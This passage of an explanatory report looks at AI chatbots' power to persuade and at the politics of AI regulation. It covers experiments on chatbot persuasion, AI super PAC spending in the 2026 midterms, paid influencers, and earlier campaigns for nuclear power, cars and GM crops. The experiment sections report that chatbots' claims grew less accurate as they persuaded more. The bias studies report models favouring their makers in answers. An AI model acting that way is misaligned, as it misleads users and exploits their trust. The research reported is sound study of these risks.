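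Some techniques from the study of human persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values (moral reframing), did worse than the plain instruction. Making more factual claims seemed to work. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between the versions that Hackenburg and colleagues tried.

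Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining everything that worked would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

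This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that a model told to produce many claims runs out of good ones. If so, an honest chatbot could in principle persuade just as well, as long as enough true facts support its side.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

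Ten points would be less remarkable if any competent person could do the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, all arguing by text about ten British policy questions. The strongest group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the effects in percentage points, relative to people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

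| Persuader | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human persuaders.

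The AI's advantage came from volume. A debater typically took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the restriction changed length and speed together, we can't tell which mattered more. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that these systems have discovered a superior form of rhetoric. They argue about as well as a very good debater but cover far more material.

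Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Evidence that this kind of persuasion works does not show that it is legitimate.

All of this happened in text, which favors the machine. A canvasser who persuades people well on a doorstep may do much worse at a keyboard, and strangers on a survey website have no reason to trust one another as friends or colleagues do.

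### From opinions to actions

Most campaigns aim to get people to act, not just agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After talking to a chatbot, participants could visit a separate website and sign with their name and email address. In the first experiment, those the chatbot had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted about something neutral, and they gave slightly more money to the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, they were 19.7 points more likely to sign.

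Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation between how much the conversations changed opinions and how many signatures they added. In the second experiment, the instruction to supply information about the issue changed opinions the most of eight strategies and added the fewest signatures, though it still increased signing by 16 points. This may be because the changes of opinion came mostly from people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

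If the number of claims drives opinions but not actions, the 2025 results on size, post-training and prompting may be a poor guide to which chatbot would get people to protest against a data centre or write to a senator about AI. Most Americans already favour regulating AI, so a chatbot that got a few more of them to act might accomplish more than one that persuaded a few more people to agree.

The contest with human fundraisers provides similar evidence about the size of the effect. In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, compared with a neutral chat. An AI instructed to explain what a donation achieves increased them by 21.3 pence, over three times as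 much. However, signing a petition and giving away part of an unexpected pound are both easy, and neither experiment shows that a chatbot could get people to do anything that requires much effort or sacrifice.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. That is a lot for a single conversation, and makes it unlikely that people had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

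A longer follow-up found much smaller effects. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the experiments with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

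A warning may also weaken the effect from the start. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which randomly chosen participants read a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds. As its title indicates, the warning gave some protection. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Perhaps people need to know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, not just that it is a chatbot.

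### Do chatbots favour AI and the companies that make it?

Unlike the persuaders in these experiments, an ordinary chatbot has no instructions to argue for one side. But its answers might still favour its maker's interests, and people may well ask it whether AI needs more regulation.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models are more critical of every company, so they estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated their own maker than would be expected from how those models treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. On their scale, 0 is impartial, and 1 means entirely favourable to the model's own maker and entirely unfavourable to every other company. xAI's models scored 0.15,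 DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of bias in the models of Google, Meta or Alibaba.

One of Finke and Casper's questions comes close to AI policy. They gave DeepSeek's newest model an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model said no, and added that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits for scraping copyrighted data. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was especially favourable to DeepSeek, so it isn't typical.

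Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for bias in answers that should not depend on a company's name. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned in passing that they were thinking of investing in a particular company. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. In another test, a user with an interesting job asked for research on whether to take a duller one elsewhere. A paper about how employees can reshape their work appeared in 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 often mentioned a possible conflict of interest when the offer was from Anthropic, but most other models never did in this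 test. A user who saw only one answer could hardly detect the bias, since the paper is real and relevant.

The two studies disagree about OpenAI, so the bias probably depends a good deal on the question asked. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, which makes Claude look worse by comparison. Finke and Casper found that the newest models from the four biased companies showed the least bias. That could be progress, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper also don't know whether any company intended the bias, which could have arisen by accident in training.

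A chatbot could be fair about its maker and still be partial to AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to recommend options in several fields repeatedly ranked AI first. But none of these studies measured whether this changed users' opinions of AI or of laws about AI. The effect of any single conversation is probably slight. However, Finke and Casper point out that people have diverse biases, while an AI's biases are the same in every copy and so don't average out across hundreds of millions of conversations.

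### From one mind to the whole public

Suppose that a campaign builds a chatbot that moves people by 10 points, that 40% of the effect survives a month, and that the chatbot reaches a tenth of the public. The average agreement of the whole public then changes by

10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 percentage points.

This estimate assumes that opponents don't reply with their own chatbots. If only 14% of the effect survives, as it did after five to ten months, the one-point change shrinks to 0.14 points. An ordinary poll, with a margin of error of about three points, would detect neither. Both figures are changes in average agreement, not in the share of people on each side. How many people move from opposition to support depends on how many started near the middle.

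This calculation leaves out the difficulty of getting people's attention. If a tenth of American adults, roughly 27 million people, each talked to the chatbot for nine minutes, they would spend about four million hours talking about politics with it. In the experiments, researchers paid people to do this. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in both the 2025 and the 2026 study that persuasive conversations of this length may be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Field experiments on election campaigns are a better test of persuasion when nobody pays voters to listen. Unlike campaigns, the companies that run popular chatbots already have hundreds of millions of people talking to their products every week.

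Repetition could make the effect larger. If someone had the same kind of conversation every month, each one added 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survived until the next, the person would have moved 14 points after the second conversation. After many conversations, the change would reach nearly 17 points after each one and fall to just under 7 before the next. If a tenth of the public had these conversations, average agreement would rise by between 0.7 and 1.7 points. Each new conversation would probably add less than the one before, though, because people who already agree have less room to move and the arguments would no longer be new to them.

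The sum also assumes that people don't talk to one another. Someone convinced by a chatbot may pass the argument on to friends, which would extend the effect beyond the tenth of the public that the campaign reached. Friends may also talk the person out of it. These experiments followed individuals, so they can't show which happens more often.

A petition signature still counts after the persuasion behind it has faded. If a chatbot reached a tenth of American adults and made each of them 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, it would collect about five million extra signatures, even if everyone had forgotten the conversation a year later. That figure assumes the same captive attention as the others and is surely too high. But a campaign that achieved only a tenth of it could still deliver half a million names to Congress, without any visible change in the polls.

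## Advertising, paid influencers and election money

Campaign spending, like petitions, can put pressure on Congress. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, two networks of political committees spent more than $100 million on opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation. Much of the money on both sides came from people who build AI or invest in it.

Spending like this could influence what voters think of AI, who gets elected, and what legislators dare to propose. The network that wants light regulation did not make AI popular, and it lost most of its riskier races in November. Its effect on what legislators propose is much harder to see, and may well be larger.

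### How the money travels

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is the largest one devoted to AI. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. They had given $125 million by early November, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

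Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other groups. Of the about $52 million it had paid out, $20 million went to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which is aimed at Republicans. Those two groups buy the ads, text messages and leaflets. For the plan to influence policy, the ads must help the candidate win, and the winner must then vote as the donors hoped.

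Public First, the rival network, wants stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by one count before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gift on elections. The gift can still support election spending indirectly, because paying for the group's other work frees up other donors' money for elections.

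Voters can trace only some of this money. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and neither does Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future that runs ads about issues instead of candidates. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, has complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies. Both companies were registered on the same day and give mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If the complaint is right, the arrangement hides which firms made the ads.

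Any total depends on who counted and when. CNBC (2026) added up election filings to the end of June, and Sledge counted them shortly before the vote. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, used a tracker run by the writer Molly White. NDTV Profit's post-election figures are larger, partly because Public First supplied its own.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Source and date |
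|---|---|---|
| Both networks, on 40 candidates, to the end of June | at least $44 million | CNBC, 9 July |
| Both networks, in primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge, 29 October |
| All AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan, 5 November |
| Leading the Future, on the midterms | at least $54 million | NDTV Profit, after the election |
| Public First, on the midterms, by its own count | over $63 million | NDTV Profit, after the election |

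The last two rows total $117 million, well above Stan's $79 million. Spending outside House and Senate races explains at least a little of the gap, since Leading the Future put over $2 million into the race for governor of Florida.

### What the ads were about

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", the movement around President Trump. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The same donors paid for both. Also in Texas, one of Public First's committees backed a Republican and another backed a Democrat. None of these four ads mentioned AI, and Koltai found that ads from both networks often left it out.

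Leading the Future made its case openly at first. Its first television ad against Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress, argued that his AI safety bill would "crush innovation" and cost jobs. The ad also claimed that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. That was inaccurate, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Bores had received donations from people in the effective altruism movement, which Bankman-Fried had once funded.

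An ad that never mentions AI is very unlikely to change anyone's view of AI, so it can only help decide who gets elected. Interest groups of all kinds advertise on whatever wins votes locally, so leaving AI out doesn't prove that the strategists thought their own case was unpopular, though we would expect them to leave it out if they did.

Their opponents were willing to talk about technology. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which campaigns ran ads on "tech accountability". Democrats ran them at more than four times the Republican rate. It found only two ads from 2020 to 2024 in which Democrats or their allies mentioned Big Tech. One of the new ads attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for having the support of an AI super PAC.

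The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, included "surveillance" and "online safety" in its search terms, so many of these ads may have had little to do with AI. It argues that campaigns test messages before paying to air them, so their many independent decisions to use this one are good evidence that it works. Those decisions are evidence of what campaign consultants believed, but consultants copy one another, and a message that tests well may still change few votes.

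### Influencers and image advertising

Campaigns to change what people think of AI have mostly used issue ads and paid influencers. Build American AI began in October 2025, and by late August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It also advertises a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up, or roughly a dollar a name. The people on the list are real, but the list is weak evidence of how many Americans would have offered their support unprompted.

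In spring 2026 the group also paid lifestyle influencers to praise American innovation. Marketing agencies then offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans' jobs and their children's data. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarises these details from a WIRED investigation. One influencer, with 1.4 million followers, labelled her post as an ad but did not at first name the sponsor. OpenAI said that it had no corporate ties to Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no money.

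In November, The Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, published evidence of a larger and less open operation. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles in at least two dozen AI campaigns. Some articles defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". Most of the posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them.

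The evidence comes from links. Clicking one sent the reader through a tracking address, which recorded the influencer and the campaign, before the article opened. Many of the final pages carried a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm, as the source of the visit. In its 2023 terms, Urban Legend promises creators a fee for each click, sign-up or similar action it tracks.

That is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence that a given influencer was paid for a given post, and it usually doesn't identify the client. Only one post openly named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment, and most of its campaigns have nothing to do with AI. Three of the promoted articles argued for caution. The investigation also didn't measure whether the posts changed readers' minds.

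AI companies also promote themselves by advertising their products. OpenAI has been paying influencers to make ChatGPT seem part of everyday life, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*. This may sell subscriptions, but it seems unlikely to win political support, since Americans have been using AI more while their opinion of it has worsened.

### The industry's defence

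Leading the Future's supporters can fairly reply that their critics also spend money on this debate. By its own count, Public First spent more on the midterms than Leading the Future did. It presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although Transformer notes that its only disclosed donor is an enormous technology company. Each side also points to the other's money. When Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift, it said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to more regulation. Zac Moffatt, who helps run Leading the Future, says the group wants innovation along with "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities".

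This is a reasonable defence of the ads that argued about Bores's bill or the merits of data centres. A voter who hears only that AI is dangerous may well benefit from hearing about the downsides of regulation. The defence doesn't justify an ad that praises a candidate for supporting Trump, or a post whose readers can't tell that somebody paid for it, because neither informs anyone about AI policy. For the same reason, it doesn't justify Public First's ads about Trump.

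### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents. He came second in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan on 23 June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan's figures of 5 November. Sledge's count of 29 October puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, over 40% of everything they spent on primaries. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report last updated in July, puts the total above $29 million when other technology donors are included.

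Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on data centres. So although the result looks like a win for Leading the Future, the group failed if its aim was to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress.

The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group allied with him, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of the seat. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, also thought the attack had given him a boost. But the attack came about a month after he entered a crowded race, when a little-known candidate would naturally poll badly, and he later benefited from $15 million of spending on his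 side. From the result alone, we can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of the publicity they brought him or the ads supporting him.

### Why 41 out of 48 says so little

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed (85%) won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). However, Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would almost certainly have won anyway. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

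The raw counts can be misleading, as some invented odds for the candidates' chances without the groups' help show. Suppose that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 50% chance. About 43 would be expected to win, slightly more than the 41 who did. If three of Public First's 17 candidates each had a 97% chance and the other 14 each had a 50% chance, about ten would be expected to win, and ten did.

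A better test would compare the backed candidates' results with forecasts made before the money arrived. It should also compare them with similar candidates in the same election who got no AI money, since a national swing affects both groups. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a committee chose at random where to run its ads and then compared the votes in places with and without them, but committees rarely want to do this with millions of dollars at stake.

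White's tracker covers crypto and AI money together. In *Election results*, White counted on election night 88 seats where these super PACs had spent money in the primaries, and the spending achieved its goal in 80 of them. But only 72% of the dollars were on the winning side, so the super PACs did worse where they spent more. This would be expected if much of the money went into hard-fought races, some with rich donors on both sides.

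The same caution applies to the industry's most embarrassing defeat. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, while NDTV Profit puts the network's spending at over $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the election results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

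It was an expensive failure, but it isn't good evidence that AI money loses elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that much of the money arrived in the last weeks, as the seat looked less and less safe, and that Democrats won across the country, including in Texas. A committee that steps in to help candidates in trouble will back many losers even if its ads work.

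Exit polls are also inconclusive. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. Yet in the spring only 6% of registered voters ranked AI among their top two issues. Concern may have grown since then, but people also tend to call a serious issue important when a pollster names it. Many of the 56% would probably have voted for the same party anyway.

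### What field experiments suggest

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, the kind of test that the midterms lacked. In a typical experiment, a campaign visits, phones or writes to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later compare their choices with those of voters it didn't contact. Their best estimate is that this contact has, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

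The likely reason is party loyalty. By November most voters know which party they prefer, and a leaflet gives them little reason to switch. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party and many voters have barely heard of them, so voters are easier to persuade. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where it thought ads would do more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. On this evidence, that strategy was sensible, but the group's money for Graham went into the sort of race where persuasion usually fails.

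Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people when they made contact long before election day, though the effect faded. They also succeeded when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. The second exception might help the industry's critics more than the industry, since learning that a candidate takes money from AI billionaires could put off a wavering supporter.

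Most of these experiments tested doorstep visits, calls and mail, and few tested television or online video. An average effect of zero is also consistent with small effects that could decide a close race. Still, the experiments are a good reason to distrust claims that AI money caused a general-election result if there is no comparison group.

### What legislators dare to propose

A super PAC can influence legislators who fear being its next target, even if its spending sways no voters. Molly White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would hardly affect AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had already used this method in 2024, building a huge fund to punish opponents and reward allies of either party.

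Deterrence is hard to detect because there is no record of the bills that legislators were afraid to write. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act shortly after the first ads against Bores. The timing suggests the ads may have influenced her, but she was also hearing from lobbyists and the bill's supporters. An online newsletter, *The Influence Machine*, repeats a claim that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid positions in favour of AI safety. The claim is third-hand and comes from unnamed contacts, so it deserves little weight.

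The money did not scare every politician. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his primary for the state senate. Weigel noted that crypto was different, because few Americans own it and few voters were angry about it. Legislators who defied Fairshake risked many hostile ads for little gain, but defying the AI industry may win votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI money.

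Leading the Future's support also did not guarantee that candidates would agree with its donors afterwards. Byron Donalds, whom it backed in the Florida governor's race, came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. McAdams, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal guardrails. Donors more reliably get a hearing. In a 2016 experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local campaign donors, but only randomly chosen offices learned that the visitors had donated. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew. A meeting gives the donor a chance to object before a bill is finished, though it doesn't guarantee a vote.

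Leading the Future named Bores as its target in late 2025, before the 2026 primaries. To look for deterrence, one could compare members of Congress who faced a primary in 2026 with senators who weren't up for re-election. If the threat worked, the members facing primaries should have sponsored fewer AI safety bills in the following months. A later attack, made after some primaries were over, would also allow a comparison between members who still had a primary ahead of them and members who didn't.

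Deterring a few senators could stop a bill. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election, so 41 opponents can block one. That helps groups that only want to prevent federal regulation, but Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state AI laws, which also takes 60 votes.

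## Earlier technologies and data centres: promotion, new rules, compensation and consent

The AI industry's political campaign is little more than a year old, too new to show what sustained pressure can do. Earlier industries and governments spent decades trying to win acceptance for nuclear power, cars and genetically modified crops. They advertised, rewrote laws, held consultations and offered money, and a few gave communities the right to refuse. Nobody ran these efforts as experiments, so every success or failure has more than one possible explanation, but they lasted long enough to show which effects endured. Companies that build data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, are now trying many of the same methods.

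### Promotion

In his 1947 essay *The Engineering of Consent*, the American publicist Edward Bernays used the title phrase to mean winning support for an idea through research and tested techniques, such as finding the leaders people trust and staging events that newspapers would cover as news. In 1929, while working for the American Tobacco Company, he had arranged for young women to smoke in New York's Easter parade and call their cigarettes "torches of freedom".

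Women's share of American cigarette purchases rose from about 5% in 1923 to 12% in 1929 and 18% in 1935. But about half of that rise had come by 1929, the year of the parade, and much of the story of the parade's influence comes from Bernays, who had publicity services to sell.

Governments have promoted technologies on a much larger scale. President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace at the United Nations in December 1953, and American officials followed it with exhibitions and films about the benefits of nuclear energy. Japan was the hardest place to try this, because in March 1954, nine years after Hiroshima, fallout from an American bomb test had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1955, the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* co-sponsored an exhibition in Tokyo that drew more than 350,000 visitors. According to American surveys cited by the historian Peter Kuznick, the share of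 Japanese people who saw the atom as harmful fell from 70% in 1956 to 30% in 1958.

The exhibitions may not have caused all of this huge change. Public anger over the fishing boat was fading anyway, Japan had little fuel of its own, and its government wanted reactors.

The goodwill was also fragile. In 1975 a Harris poll found 63% of Americans in favour of building more nuclear plants and 19% against. Opinion turned after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and majorities opposed new plants for most of the 1980s. Twenty years of promotion had not prepared people for an accident, and may have made it more of a shock. But construction first stopped for economic reasons rather than because of public opinion. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade, largely because costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than they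 had expected.

### The belief that opposition is ignorance

Promoters of nuclear power often assumed that people feared it because they didn't understand it, a belief critics call the deficit model. If it were right, people who know more science should be much friendlier to new technologies. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that better-informed people had more favourable attitudes to science, but the correlation was only about 0.08, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. In 1995 Geoffrey Evans and John Durant found that people in Britain who knew more science were keener on science in general but more opposed to morally contentious research, such as work on human embryos.

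Sometimes the experts lack the relevant knowledge. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Scientists told farmers the restrictions would last about three weeks. They had relied on how caesium behaves in clay, but in peaty upland soil it kept getting into the grass, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they distrusted the scientists partly because the scientists knew so little about hill farming, a problem that teaching the farmers more physics would not have fixed.

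Facts can still persuade. The chatbots that moved British opinion by ten points did so largely by supplying factual claims. But there is little evidence for the deficit model's much stronger prediction that most opposition would disappear if the public knew what experts know.

### How streets came to belong to cars

American motor interests were more successful, partly because they changed the rules as well as promoting the product. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how city people in the early 1920s saw the street as a place to walk and for children to play. When a car killed someone, they generally blamed the driver. In Cincinnati in 1923, about 42,000 people signed a petition to require a device on every car that limited it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against the measure, and voters rejected it.

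The scare united the car industry. Its trade association offered newspapers free, ready-written articles on accidents, which tended to blame the pedestrian. Motoring clubs sponsored safety lessons in schools, and Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone too ignorant to cross a city street properly. Los Angeles passed a traffic law in 1925 that confined pedestrians to crossings, and a committee under the commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, used it as the basis for a model law that many other cities copied.

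This change far outlasted the effects of most campaigns. California police could fine people for harmless jaywalking until 2023. A law has an advantage over an advertisement because parents and schools teach children to obey it long after its original supporters are gone.

But the campaign may have mattered less than the growing number of cars. Registrations in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1929, so more voters drove, and walking in the road became dangerous regardless of the law. Cars also took over the streets in Britain, which never made jaywalking a general offence. Norton shows clearly what the motor interests did, but it is harder to say how different American streets would look if they had done nothing.

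AI companies share one of the motor industry's advantages, a fast-growing number of users, but so far those users have not become political allies as drivers did.

### Consultation that came too late

British shoppers initially accepted genetically modified (GM) food. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold a tomato purée that was clearly labelled as GM and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. Also in 1996, the government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. Monsanto, an American company that sold GM seeds, spent about £1 million on British advertising in 1998, and its leaked polling showed support collapsing in the same period. By the end of 1999 the big supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

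The government organised a national debate only after that. The debate, "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks in the summer of 2003, with more than 600 meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. More than half of those who returned a questionnaire never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

These people had chosen to take part and were not typical. In a representative survey by the debate's independent evaluators, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and a large group did neither. The organisers had partly foreseen this, and had also recruited 77 people with no previous involvement. These recruits met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about the subject, and met again. They came to see more possible benefits for medicine and poor countries, but also grew more worried about the risks, whereas under the deficit model learning should have reassured them.

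The timing made it hard for the debate to influence anything. Companies had already applied to sell GM crops in Europe, the government's large field trials had not yet reported, and ministers had not explained how they would use the results. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of maize under strict conditions. Its maker, Bayer, gave up on it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. An earlier debate might have gone better, but it would still have had to overcome the distrust left by mad cow disease.

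### Offering money

Compensation should reduce opposition to a facility if people object because it burdens them. But in 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that payment can undermine the sense of civic duty that makes people donate blood. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) tested a similar idea on another civic duty, living near nuclear waste.

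A 1993 survey covered 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste repository. At first, 50.8% said they would accept it. When interviewers asked the same people whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament also decided to compensate them, support fell to 24.6%. The offers ranged from $2,175 to $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference, as Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) notes. In a second sample of 206 residents elsewhere, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

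Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call this motivation crowding-out. People who would accept the waste as a duty to their country stop seeing it as a duty once somebody offers to pay, and the payment is too small to make up for the lost motive. They considered two other explanations. Some people might have been holding out for more money, but when interviewers raised the offer, only one person who had refused the first offer accepted the higher one. People might also have taken the payment as a sign that the site was dangerous. Few said so when asked, though people may not always know why an offer makes them uneasy.

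The actual votes don't fit this account neatly. Voters in Wolfenschiessen later approved the facility, after its developers had promised the community substantial payments, but voters in the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, blocked it in 1995 and again in 2002. Perhaps money for a whole community seems less like a bribe than money for individuals, or perhaps people answer a hypothetical question more nobly than they vote.

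Frey and Jegen review a wider range of evidence and conclude that crowding-out is real and can sometimes outweigh the ordinary attraction of a higher price. But other researchers have looked for crowding-out and not found it, and some payments have increased blood donations. Someone who offers a community money to influence its decision therefore can't be sure whether the offer will make people more or less willing to agree.

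### The right to refuse

Finland and Sweden have found sites for their most dangerous nuclear waste, but the United States has not. The most obvious difference is who could refuse a site.

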